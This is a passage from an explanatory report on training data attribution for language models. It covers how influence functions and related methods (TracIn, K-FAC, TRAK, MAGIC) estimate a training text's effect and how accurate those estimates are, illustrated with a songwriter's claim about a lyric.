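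If a developer owed a songwriter something because its model depended on a lyric, it would make sense for the duty to extend to fine-tuned copies of the model. These copies start from the same weights, and the experiments with books suggest that they can keep text their users never see. A duty that ended with fine-tuning would also be easy to avoid, because fine-tuning costs far less than pretraining. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues make the related legal argument that a model containing copies of a work may carry those copies into every country where a company distributes it.

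Someone would still have to establish where a model came from. The order test can do this for many fine-tuned models, but it requires the original training order, which usually only the developer has. The songwriter can't run the test, and the developer may have little reason to run it if doing so could make the developer share the liability. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest publishing the order of some harmless part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles. Outsiders could then check a model's origin without access to the rest, because the test links a model to the whole training run rather than to any particular text.

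A distilled student is a harder case. If it can reproduce the lyric, the songwriter can point to that output, and how the lyric got there matters less. Otherwise, the claim has to rest on influence that passed through the teacher's outputs, which no experiment described here can measure for a single text. A duty based only on descent from the teacher would cover every model trained on any of the teacher's outputs, including models the lyric didn't affect. It would also cover more models with each generation, while the lyric's likely contribution shrank.

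Requiring a developer to correct a teacher model would not reliably fix the students distilled from it. Models that other companies have already downloaded or distilled would stay as they are, and even a student distilled after the correction may not inherit it. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) tested eight methods for making a teacher rely less on misleading patterns in its data. Ordinary distillation did not consistently preserve the improvement, and in many cases the students relied on those patterns more than their teachers did. Unlearning a text such as a song is a different task from removing a bias, but a developer that has done it in one model would still need to test each of that model's students separately.

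## How influence functions and related methods estimate an example's effect

Banaei and colleagues measured what one exposure does to a model by repeating a stage of training with their own documents inserted. Nobody can do that separately for each of billions of texts. Influence functions instead use calculus on the finished model to estimate the leave-one-out effect, which is how the model's behaviour would change if the developer retrained it without one example. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s to study how far one observation can shift an estimate, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought it into deep learning.

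The behaviour is usually the model's loss on one chosen text, called the query. A researcher who wants to find out which lyrics led a model to write a particular song uses that song as the query. A lyric has a large positive influence if the model would have been less likely to write the song without it.

### Deriving the formula

Suppose training found the weights $\theta^*$ with the lowest average loss over $n$ examples. Now give one of those examples, $z$, a little extra weight $\varepsilon$, and let the best weights shift in response:

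$$\theta^*_\varepsilon = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \mathcal{L}(z_i;\theta) + \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(z;\theta) .$$

Setting $\varepsilon = 0$ gives the original model. Setting $\varepsilon = 1/n$ adds a second copy of $z$ to the sum, and setting $\varepsilon = -1/n$ removes $z$ from it.

At a minimum the gradient is zero, and it has to stay zero as $\varepsilon$ changes. Differentiating that condition with respect to $\varepsilon$ at $\varepsilon = 0$ gives

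$$H\,\frac{d\theta^*_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla\mathcal{L}(z;\theta^*) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta^*_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z;\theta^*) .$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. It describes how steeply the loss rises as the weights move in each direction away from the minimum.

To find the effect on the query $q$, multiply this shift by the gradient of the query's loss. Removing $z$ means $\varepsilon = -1/n$, so the two minus signs cancel:

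$$\mathcal{L}(q;\theta^*_{-z}) - \mathcal{L}(q;\theta^*) \;\approx\; \frac1n\, \nabla\mathcal{L}(q;\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla\mathcal{L}(z;\theta^*) .$$

The factors are easiest to read from right to left. The gradient of $z$ gives the direction in which $z$ was pushing the weights. The inverse Hessian converts that push into a movement of the weights, which is larger in directions that the other examples constrain less. The query's gradient then converts this movement into a change in the query's loss.

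In this version, a positive score means that removing $z$ raises the query's loss, so $z$ helped. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) uses this convention and points out that Koh and Liang's formula has the opposite sign because it describes adding weight to an example. Many papers also drop the factor $1/n$, which doesn't change how examples rank but means the score is no longer the predicted change in loss.

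### A regression with one weight

The formula is easy to check on a model small enough to retrain by hand. The model predicts $y = wx$, its loss on an example is $\tfrac12(y-wx)^2$, and it trains on the four points $(1,1)$, $(2,2)$, $(3,3)$ and $(4,7)$. The best weight is $\sum xy / \sum x^2 = 42/30 = 1.4$, and the Hessian is a single number, $30/4 = 7.5$. The query is a new point, $(1,2)$, with loss 0.18 and gradient $-0.6$.

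For the point $(4,7)$, the model predicts 5.6, so the gradient of its loss is $-(7-5.6)\times 4 = -5.6$. The formula predicts that removing the point would change $w$ by $\tfrac14 \times \tfrac{1}{7.5} \times (-5.6)$, or about $-0.187$. Multiplying by $-0.6$ gives a predicted rise of 0.112 in the query's loss. Retraining on the other three points gives $w = 1$ exactly, and the query's loss rises by 0.32.

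| Point removed | Estimated change in $w$ | Actual change in $w$ | Estimated change in query loss | Actual change in query loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | +0.013 | +0.014 | −0.0080 | −0.0082 |
| (2, 2) | +0.053 | +0.062 | −0.032 | −0.035 |
| (3, 3) | +0.120 | +0.171 | −0.072 | −0.088 |
| (4, 7) | −0.187 | −0.400 | +0.112 | +0.320 |

The estimates have the correct signs and rank the four points correctly, but they are too small in magnitude, and the largest error is for the most influential point. The formula uses the curvature from all four points, but removing $(4,7)$ reduces $\sum x^2$ from 30 to 14, so $w$ changes much more than the formula predicts.

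This error shrinks as the dataset grows. With 100 copies of each point, the estimate for removing one copy of $(4,7)$ is off by only about 0.5%. But removing all 100 copies changes $w$ by $-0.4$, while the 100 separate estimates add up to $-0.187$. The same problem arises for the famous lyric with 300 copies, where good estimates for single copies can add up to a poor estimate for the song. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) say that the methods in *Bergson*, a software library for training data attribution, treat the effect of removing a group as roughly the sum of the individual effects.

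### What the derivation assumes

The derivation needs the weights to be at a true minimum, because it starts from a gradient of zero. It also needs the Hessian to be positive definite, meaning that the loss curves upwards in every direction. If the loss is flat in some direction, the Hessian has no inverse and there is no single best set of weights to shift.

Large neural networks meet neither condition. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, explain that networks with many weights usually have many equally good solutions, and that developers stop training before it converges to save money and avoid overfitting. Away from a minimum, the loss can curve downwards in some directions, along which the formula would move the weights the wrong way.

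The usual fix is to replace $H$ with $G + \mu I$. $G$ is the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation to the Hessian that treats the network's outputs as linear in its weights. It never has negative curvature. $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\mu$ is a small positive number called damping. If the curvature in some direction is 0.0001, its inverse is 10,000, and that direction could dominate the score. Adding damping of $\mu = 0.1$ reduces the inverse to about 10.

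This makes the calculation possible but changes what it estimates. Grosse and colleagues explain that the repaired formula estimates how the trained model's parameters would respond to a change in the weight on $z$ if a penalty kept the model close to its current parameters and its current outputs on the training data. Retraining from scratch has no such penalty and could produce a quite different model. The next section takes up the empirical question of how closely the two agree.

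### Replacing the inverse Hessian

For a model with 7 billion weights, the Hessian has about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries. Storing them at two bytes each would take about 100 million terabytes, and inverting the matrix would be even harder.

The formula needs only the product of $H^{-1}$ with the query's gradient, so a researcher can compute that product once and compare it with each training example's gradient. Early methods approximated the product by repeatedly correcting an estimate, but this often took thousands of rounds, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient. Newer methods assume a simpler form for the curvature.

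Gradient similarity ignores curvature by setting $H = I$, so the score is the dot product of the two gradients, or the cosine of the angle between them. This can change which text scores highest. Suppose a model has two weights. The first affects common phrasing, which many texts constrain, and has a curvature of 100. The second affects an unusual rhyme scheme and has a curvature of 1. The query's gradient is $(10, 1)$, text A's is $(1, 0)$, and text B's is $(0, 2)$. The dot products are 10 for A, which shares common phrasing with the query, and 2 for B, which shares the rhyme scheme. Dividing by the curvature first gives 0.1 for A and 2 for B. B now scores higher because few other texts could have taught the model that rhyme scheme.

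TrackStar reduces the compute needed to estimate curvature by compressing the gradients first. It multiplies each gradient by random matrices that reduce it to a much shorter list of numbers while roughly preserving dot products. It then measures how the compressed gradients vary across the training examples and queries, and scales down the directions in which they vary most. Finally, it scales every gradient to the same magnitude so that a few texts with huge gradients don't top every ranking. The resulting score measures similarity and can't be read as a predicted change in loss, which matters little for finding relevant texts but would matter a great deal if the scores were used to set payments.

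K-FAC, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, keeps the full gradients and simplifies the matrix. Consider one layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, and so about 16.8 million weights. At a single token, the gradient for the weight between input $i$ and output $j$ is the product $a_i s_j$, where $a_i$ is the input's activity and $s_j$ is the gradient at the output. The curvature linking two weights is therefore an average of four factors, $a_i a_k s_j s_l$. K-FAC makes two approximations:

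1. It ignores curvature between different layers.
2. Within a layer, it replaces the average of the product with a product of two averages, one for $a_i a_k$ and one for $s_j s_l$.

The layer's full curvature matrix has $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ entries. The two smaller matrices of averages, $A$ and $S$, have 16.8 million entries each, and inverting them separately gives the inverse of the whole:

$$(A \otimes S)^{-1} = A^{-1} \otimes S^{-1} ,$$

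where $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which builds a large matrix from every pairing of entries in two small ones.

EK-FAC corrects K-FAC by keeping the directions it identifies but measuring the curvature along each of them directly, in another pass over the data. Grosse and colleagues found it about as accurate as the older repeated-correction method and orders of magnitude faster, and in 2023 they used it on a model with 52 billion weights. In a small comparison by Sindlinger and colleagues, K-FAC and EK-FAC ranked texts almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.97. In the same comparison, compressing only the query's gradient, as Grosse and colleagues had done to save memory, had a larger effect. The resulting rankings correlated with those from random compression at between 0.20 and 0.75.

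Implementations also differ in which weights they include. Grosse and colleagues used only the feed-forward layers, and Sindlinger and colleagues left the output layer out of their K-FAC calculation. *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (2026) instead proposes working from the output layer, because gradients are largest there. A large gradient doesn't necessarily mean a large influence, since influence also depends on curvature. Two reports of a lyric's "influence" may therefore be based on different parts of the same network.

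### Following the training run

All these methods use only the final weights, so they give two identical copies of a lyric the same score even if one appeared at the start of training and the other at the end. Trajectory methods use the record of the training run.

The simplest, TracIn, adds up what happened whenever the model trained on $z$. A step on $z$ with learning rate $\eta$ lowers the query's loss by about $\eta$ times the dot product of the two gradients at that moment. In full, TracIn would sum this over every step that used $z$:

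$$\text{TracIn}(z,q) = \sum_{t\,:\,z \text{ in batch } t} \eta_t\, \nabla\mathcal{L}(q;\theta_{t-1})^\top \nabla\mathcal{L}(z;\theta_{t-1}) .$$

In practice, researchers evaluate the gradients at a few saved checkpoints. TracIn scores a text by the improvement it made when the model trained on it, so a lyric that helped at step 10,000 keeps its full score even if later training erased the effect.

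Unrolling adds the missing part. Suppose the model trained on $z$ once, at step $s$. Leaving $z$ out shifts the weights slightly after that step, and every later step changes the size and direction of the shift. For plain gradient descent, and leaving out a constant for the batch size, the effect on the finished model is about

$$\eta_s\, \nabla\mathcal{L}(q;\theta_T)^\top \left[\prod_{t=s+1}^{T} (I - \eta_t H_t)\right] \nabla\mathcal{L}(z;\theta_{s-1}) ,$$

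where $H_t$ is the Hessian for batch $t$. In the earlier example of averaging a stream of numbers, the Hessian is 1 and the product becomes $(1-\eta)^k$, which is exactly the rate at which a wild reading faded.

The same formula shows where the inverse Hessian comes from. Imagine a run that trains on $z$ at every step, near a fixed minimum with curvature $h$. The contributions from the latest exposure, the one before it and so on add up to

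$$\eta + \eta(1-\eta h) + \eta(1-\eta h)^2 + \dots = \frac1h .$$

The ordinary influence function therefore estimates an example's effect on a model that has trained on its data repeatedly until it converged. Language models typically see most of their pretraining data only once, so for them the inverse Hessian represents repeated training that did not take place.

MAGIC carries out the unrolling exactly. It works backwards through the whole training run from the query's loss to compute the derivative of that loss with respect to the weight on every training example at once. The derivative is exact for that run, but using it to predict the effect of removing examples still assumes that the loss changes linearly with their weights. MAGIC has to recover the model's state at each step, and storing every state would take far too much space. The original scheme stores a number of states that grows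 logarithmically with the number of steps and recomputes the rest. Quirke and colleagues added a version that recomputes less but stores a number of states that grows with the square root of the number of steps, on the order of 100 for a run of 10,000 steps.

As a compromise, SOURCE divides training into a few segments and treats the curvature and gradients as constant within each, so it needs only a few checkpoints.

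The formula above also assumes plain gradient descent, while most language models have been trained with AdamW. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) derives a version that follows AdamW's running averages as well as the weights. The compute it needs grows in proportion to the number of training steps, as it does for the efficient version of the plain formula. Its scores matched actual retraining better in all four test settings. The remaining error came mostly from the linear approximation and grew with the learning rate and with the number of steps after the example.

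### Regression over retrained models

Datamodels avoid calculus altogether. A researcher trains many models, each on a different random subset $S$ of the data, and records how each one behaves on the query. A regression then finds the score $\tau_i$ for each example that best predicts the behaviour from the subset:

$$f(S) \approx b + \sum_{i \in S} \tau_i .$$

The scores need no assumption about minima or curvature because they come from real retraining. Like Zhang and colleagues' memorisation scores, they are averages over many runs, so they may not apply to the one model a company has released. The method also requires too many runs to be practical for any large language model.

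TRAK is designed to produce similar scores with far fewer models. A network behaves roughly like a linear model near its trained weights, with its gradients as the inputs. TRAK compresses those gradients with a random projection and solves the resulting regression with a formula similar to the influence function above. The original version averages the results over several trained models to reduce noise from individual runs.

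### Starting from the output

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, turn the question round. They ask how training on the generated text would change the model's predictions of its training data. Their method has four steps:

1. Take the finished model and the text it generated.
2. Make one copy of the model and train it on that text for ten steps, which makes the text more likely.
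3. Make another copy and take ten steps in the opposite direction, which makes the text less likely.
4. Calculate the loss of both copies on every training passage, and rank the passages by the absolute difference.

Swapping $z$ and $q$ leaves the influence formula, $\nabla\mathcal{L}(q)^\top H^{-1}\nabla\mathcal{L}(z)$, unchanged, so the estimated effect of the lyric on the song equals the estimated effect of the song on the lyric. The score used by Berdoz and colleagues can therefore reflect influence even though the output came after the training data. They rescale each step by a rough curvature estimate with one number per weight, so for small steps their score is close to the absolute value of an influence function with very simple curvature.

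Taking the absolute value discards the sign, so a passage that made the output less likely can rank as high as one that made it more likely, which would be a serious flaw in a royalty scheme. But the method needs the training passages' gradients only once, to estimate curvature. After that, it needs only the passages' losses to score an output, and it can score whole books or authors as easily as single passages. The tests used small GPT-2-style models trained on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia abstracts or 2 million tokens of books. In a check on four generated texts, retraining without the method's top-ranked passages raised the loss more than retraining without the passages rival methods ranked highest.

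### What each method needs

Every method in the table needs the training data, so most commercial models can't be studied this way by anyone outside the company that trained them. A pass over the data means computing something for every training example.

| Method | What it estimates | Access to the model | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | How closely two gradients align at the end of training | Final weights | One gradient pass |
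| TrackStar | The same, corrected for curvature in compressed form | Final weights | One pass to fit the curvature, one to score |
| K-FAC and EK-FAC | Response of the finished weights to a change in one example's weight | Final weights | One or two passes to fit the curvature, one to score |
| TracIn | Total direct effect of the steps that used the example | Checkpoints and learning rates | One gradient pass per checkpoint |
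| SOURCE | Effect carried through a few segments of training | Several checkpoints | Curvature and gradients for each segment |
| MAGIC | Exact derivative for one training run | Full control of the run, which must be repeatable | A training run, plus a pass back through it for each query |
| Datamodels | Average effect over many random subsets | Ability to train from scratch | Many training runs |
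| TRAK | Approximately the same as datamodels | Final weights of one or more models | One gradient pass per model |
| Berdoz and colleagues' method | Size of the output's effect on each passage's loss | Final weights | One gradient pass to fit the curvature, then 20 training steps and two loss passes for each output |

Quirke and colleagues note that developers of open models such as Llama and Qwen publish only the final checkpoint. Outsiders can therefore use MAGIC and SOURCE on those models only for fine-tuning they do themselves.

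Computing gradients for a whole pretraining dataset takes about as much computation as training on it once. Calculating only the loss takes about a third as much, so Berdoz and colleagues' method would need about two thirds of the pretraining computation for every output it traced. That might be practical for a single lawsuit, but no service could do it for millions of songs.

### How far the methods scale

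Computing each training gradient once and storing it avoids recomputing it for every query, but the gradients are large. For a model with 8 billion weights, one gradient takes up 16 gigabytes, according to Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*. They use EK-FAC to choose a promising set of directions, then select the 2,048 combinations of those directions that best describe the training gradients in each weight matrix. They store only a plus or minus sign for each combination and one average size for each matrix. For a model with 32 billion weights, this shrinks each gradient from 62.4 gigabytes to about 116 kilobytes.

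Computing and storing one such record took about a quarter of a second on a single NVIDIA B200 processor. At that rate, a billion examples would take nearly eight processor-years, or about three days on a thousand processors, and the records would fill about 116 terabytes. The timing is for fine-tuning examples, and long pretraining documents would take longer. A large developer could afford this, but probably not a songwriters' association.

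Li, Le and colleagues (2026) also timed the queries in *LoRIF*. Their method stores each layer's compressed gradient as the product of two thin matrices, while LoGRA, the older method in the table, stores it whole. Each measured time is for a batch of 1,000 queries against the model's fine-tuning data.

| Model and method | Storage | Time for 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, LoGRA | 1,639 GiB | 782 seconds |
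| Olmo 3 7B, LoRIF, smallest version | 81 GiB | 36 seconds |
| Olmo 3 7B, LoRIF, most accurate version | 647 GiB | 470 seconds |
| Apertus 70B, LoRIF, smallest version | 334 GiB | 223 seconds |
| Apertus 70B, LoRIF, most accurate version | 1,335 GiB | 844 seconds |

Once the training gradients are stored, tracing an output of Apertus, an open model with 70 billion weights and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples, takes less than a second on average. EK-FAC needed 20 hours for 487 queries on a version of GPT-2 with only 124 million weights, because it recomputed the training gradients. It was also the most accurate method in that comparison, so the faster methods gave up some accuracy.

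Li and colleagues haven't tried this on a full pretraining corpus, and the recent papers with the largest models use even smaller datasets. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran gradient similarity, K-FAC and EK-FAC on models with up to 110 billion weights using four NVIDIA H200 processors. Their library was on average 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competitor. But each of these speed tests scored only 512 training sequences of 512 tokens, about 262,000 tokens in all. The tests show that the calculation fits in memory, but scoring a real corpus would take more computation.

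On one machine with eight older A100 processors, Quirke and colleagues completed gradient similarity for a model with 72 billion weights. They completed EK-FAC only for models with up to 14 billion, because its curvature matrices take many times more memory than the model itself. They also ran MAGIC on a model with 7 billion weights while fine-tuning it on 130 million tokens, to find out which tokens it learned biosecurity-related facts from. They used LoRA instead of training all the weights, and the run had about 1,000 steps, compared with 1.41 million in the pretraining of Olmo 3 7B.

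Researchers who study pretraining data usually search only part of it. Grosse and colleagues either selected texts that shared distinctive words with the query or scored dozens of queries in one pass, but still covered only a fraction of the corpus. Sindlinger and colleagues trained models on up to 5.6 billion tokens but scored a sample of about 5 million sentences. No method can find a lyric that isn't in the sample. In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) worked at the scale of a corpus by sorting Dolma 3, the collection used to train Olmo 3, into bins and using TrackStar to estimate how each bin affected benchmark results. This can show which kinds of text support an ability, but it is much coarser than identifying which song influenced a verse.

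A developer could avoid the extra pass by collecting gradients during training, which computes them anyway. Quirke and colleagues estimate that this adds 17% to the running time, and Liu, Zhou and colleagues' library can do it without changing the training code. These gradients are computed at each step's weights, so they suit TracIn and unrolling better than methods that need gradients at the final weights. The developer would also have to decide before training to collect them.

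## How accurate influence estimates are

The natural way to check an influence estimate is to retrain the model without the example and compare the two models. This rarely works for single examples, because two training runs on identical data can differ by more than the effect of removing one example. *RL-IF* (2026) reports this problem for models that learn by trial and error and, like most recent work, addresses it by removing many examples at once.

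### Testing scores by retraining

The standard test is the linear datamodeling score. For one query, such as a generated song, it works like this:

1. Calculate an attribution score for every training example.
2. Draw random subsets of the training data. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) uses 50 subsets, each with half the data.
3. Predict the query's loss for each subset by adding up the scores of the examples left out.
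4. Retrain a model on each subset and measure the query's actual loss.
5. Rank the subsets by predicted loss and by actual loss, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

Researchers then average the result over many queries. Suppose four lyrics, A to D, have scores of 5, 3, 1 and 0 for a song. The next table lists the six ways to remove two of them, with invented figures for the actual rise in loss.

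| Lyrics removed | Predicted rise | Actual rise | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 8 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| A and C | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| A and D | 5 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| B and C | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| B and D | 3 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| C and D | 1 | 2 | 6 | 5 |

With $d$ as the difference between the two ranks and $n$ as the number of subsets, the correlation is

$$1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6\times 8}{6\times 35} \approx 0.77 .$$

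Only the order counts, so doubling every prediction would still give 0.77. The one-weight regression in the previous section would get a perfect 1 for its four removals, although its largest estimate was only about a third of the true effect.

The test also assumes that the effects of individual examples add up. If they do, an ordinary correlation over random subsets equals the correlation between the estimated and true effects of individual examples, as Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) show in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*. A correlation of 0.3 would then mean that the estimates account for about 9% of the variation in the true effects. If examples interact, individual scores miss part of their effect. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that quite different patterns of interaction can produce the same individual scores,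 and that this test can't distinguish them.

Other tests need less retraining. Researchers can remove only the top-ranked examples and see whether the model's behaviour changes more than it does after random removals. They can also mislabel some training examples and check whether those examples receive unusual scores. Beating random choice in such tests may be only weak evidence of accuracy, since the paper on limited access reports a task in which even scores from untrained models beat it.

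Another way to test a method is to ask questions whose source documents are known and count how often it finds them. *DataDignity* (2026) trained a scoring model to find such sources. For Llama-3.2-3B, it placed 76.5% of the known sources in its top ten when the questions were plainly worded. This fell to 56.8% when the researchers replaced words with synonyms and to 14.1% when the questions were indirect. Finding a source by its wording is therefore much easier than finding it by its content, and a method can score well on a retrieval test by matching wording.

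### Removing an ability and looking for its source

Retrieval tests usually assume that a document containing a fact is where the model learned it. Sindlinger and colleagues checked this by retraining. They trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that had a chosen property. For each test question that only the full model got right, they counted how many of the ten highest-scoring training sentences had the property.

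The properties were four grammatical patterns and a set of facts linking two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland. The models were GPT-2-style, trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text. For the facts, the researchers also used a model trained on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia.

Removing a grammatical pattern from the training data often removed the model's ability to handle it. One pattern involved words such as "anymore", which usually need a negative ("I'm not playing anymore"). The largest model chose the correct sentence in 86% of pairs, but its counterpart trained on filtered data did so in 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Facts were harder to remove. Filtering lowered accuracy on them by less than four percentage points, which left only 52 usable facts for the openly licensed corpus and 261 for Wikipedia.

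Every test question came with a wrong version, such as "The boy hurt herself" for "The boy hurt himself". The researchers ranked each training sentence by its influence on the right version minus its influence on the wrong one. The table compares the best influence method for each property with BM25, a standard keyword search that gives more weight to rare words.

| Property | Influence methods, precision in the top ten | BM25 |
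|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars" | up to 86% | lower |
| Word order in questions ("Which girls ran?") | up to 51% | about the same |
| Words that need a negative | up to 51% | lower |
| "Himself" and similar words | up to 30% | 100% |
| Facts, openly licensed corpus | up to 35% | lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | up to 26% | lower |

These precisions are well above chance, since the methods selected from about five million sentences. But most of the top ten sentences for a fact did not state it or even contain both halves of it.

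The comparison with BM25 depends heavily on subtracting the score for the wrong version of each sentence. "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself" differ in one word, so the subtraction leaves a keyword search for "himself", which finds the right sentences. For a fact about Paris and France, it leaves a search for "France" alone. When the researchers ranked by the correct version only, BM25 did much better on facts. They also cite earlier work in which BM25 beat TrackStar at finding sentences that support a fact.

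Someone tracing a real output would have no wrong version to subtract. Without that subtraction, the influence rankings stayed fairly similar for facts, question word order and "there are" sentences. For the other two patterns, the correct version alone was not enough.

### When a wrong answer may be partly right

Most of the retrieved sentences that lacked the target grammatical pattern still shared something relevant with the query. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn that "the boy" goes with "himself". When the query contained a word that needs a negative, about 30% of the correct retrievals contained a different word of that kind, so the methods were finding more than exact matches.

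For the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten sentences K-FAC found named only one of a fact's two entities, and 19% named both. The single-entity sentences may have helped, because training on many mentions of "Paris" makes a model more likely to give it as an answer. Some probably scored well because they were short. About 22% of the retrieved sentences had no finite verb, like the dateline "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues scaled all gradients to the same size, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

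Counting every sentence outside the target set as an error therefore underestimates the methods' precision by an unknown amount. Retraining without the single-entity sentences would show how much they contributed. The researchers also trained only one model per condition, with the data in a different order in the full and filtered runs. Since filtering changed so few facts, some may have disappeared because of the new order rather than the missing sentences. That would lower the measured precision even for a perfect attribution method.

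### A different question from retraining

Influence functions often disagree with retraining even when the calculation is accurate. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) divide the disagreement into five parts:

1. Retraining starts from random weights, but the formula describes a change that starts from the finished model.
2. Damping keeps the changed weights close to the old ones.
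3. The formula treats the finished weights as a minimum, which they usually aren't.
4. The formula approximates a curved response with a straight line.
5. Software solves the resulting equations only approximately.

In the neural networks tested, items 1 to 3 caused most of the disagreement. Items 4 and 5, the actual calculation errors, were at least ten times smaller in most networks. For logistic regression, a simple model that meets the formula's assumptions, all five were small.

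Influence functions are good at estimating the restricted shift that Grosse and colleagues also describe, in which the finished model stays close to its current weights and outputs. The next table shows how strongly the influence rankings correlated with this shift and with two kinds of retraining, for image classifiers trained on handwritten digits.

| Network | Retraining from the original starting weights | Retraining from the finished weights | The shift described above |
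|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Each correlation comes from only 20 deleted examples, so chance alone could easily produce a value of 0.2 or −0.2. None of the figures in the first column is clearly different from zero.

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate something other than the effect of retraining a model without particular data. They argue that the estimates are still useful for finding mislabelled or unusually important examples, which is a good defence of influence functions as a research tool. That defence doesn't help a songwriter who claims that the model would have behaved differently without a particular song, because that claim is about retraining.

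### Variation between training runs

Random differences between training runs also add noise to the "true" answers that researchers use to test attribution methods. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, measured how much this lowers the scores. Let $\lambda$ be the variance caused by randomness in training, divided by the variance caused by changing the data. If testers average $R$ retrained models for each subset, a method whose real correlation is $\rho$ will appear to have a correlation of

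$$\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}} .$$

The last two columns below apply this formula to a perfect method, with $\rho = 1$.

| Model and data | $\lambda$ | Best possible result, one run per subset | Best possible result, five runs per subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| BERT, pairs of questions and sentences (QNLI) | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia articles (WikiText-2) | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

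Low published results for image classifiers may therefore partly reflect noise in the test. Vary and colleagues propose a correction that estimates $\lambda$ from as few as two runs per subset. It reproduced the usual five-run results with between a fifth and half as many retrainings.

The same figures show why testing single examples is so hard. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. If their effects added up and each subset contained half of them, removing one typical image would produce about 1/12,500 as much variance as changing the subset. The random variation between runs would be about 200 times as large as the image's effect. A single lyric in a pretraining corpus would usually be even harder to detect this way.

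Attribution scores vary between runs too. *f-INE* (2025) found that shuffling the data considerably changed the scores from influence functions, TracIn and TRAK.

In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should also measure the variation between training runs. They treat each run as one draw from a range of possible models, and ask how removing an example would change the whole range. In a small regression task, the example with the largest effect on the average prediction was different from the one with the largest effect on the range. Removing the second example hardly moved the average but made the predictions far more variable. A method that estimates only average effects would give such an example a low score.

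The previous section linked the inverse Hessian to unrolling near a fixed minimum. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also show that, under certain assumptions, a similar link holds after long enough training even when the loss isn't bowl-shaped. This helps explain why influence functions can work in neural networks.

### Near-exact results for a fixed training run

The best evidence that accurate attribution is possible comes from removing the randomness in training. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) fixed the starting weights and the order of the data. They estimated how that particular run would have ended without some examples by calculating the exact derivative through the whole run, as the previous section described.

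MAGIC's predictions of the effect of removing random 1% subsets from CIFAR-10 had a correlation of 0.96 with the results of retraining, compared with about 0.25 for the best older methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on example instructions, MAGIC's correlation was 0.97, while the older methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes, which the other methods got badly wrong.

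The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older methods, which were designed to predict an average over runs, but MAGIC's results show that the effect of removing data can be highly predictable when someone knows the whole run and can repeat it. If the effects in these tests were roughly additive, a correlation of 0.97 for groups would also mean most individual scores were close to correct.

MAGIC has limits that matter for commercial models. Its linear approximation became less accurate as the share of training data removed grew towards 20%. Each query took three to five times as much computation as training the model. The method also requires small changes in the data to have smooth effects, which many standard training procedures don't provide. Ilyas and Engstrom found that training for a few hundred steps first usually solved this, but MAGIC then can't estimate the influence of the data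 used in those steps. Their language-model tests involved only fine-tuning.

Chen and colleagues reduce the computation needed when there are many queries. One backward pass can measure a weighted mixture of queries, so they choose a small number of mixtures and reconstruct each query's scores from them. With the same number of passes, their method outperformed other available methods on an image classifier and on a language model with 92 million weights. It would still require several passes back through a complete training run.

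### Errors along the training path

Methods that follow the training run but need less compute can be far less accurate. Deng and colleagues tested the plain version of unrolling and their own AdamW version on models trained with AdamW. They left one example out of one step, repeated the remaining steps in the same order, and compared the result with both estimates.

| Model | Learning rate | Correlation, AdamW version | Correlation, plain version |
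|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 10⁻³ | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Small image classifier | 10⁻⁵ | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| GPT-2 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| GPT-2 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.67 | 0.33 |

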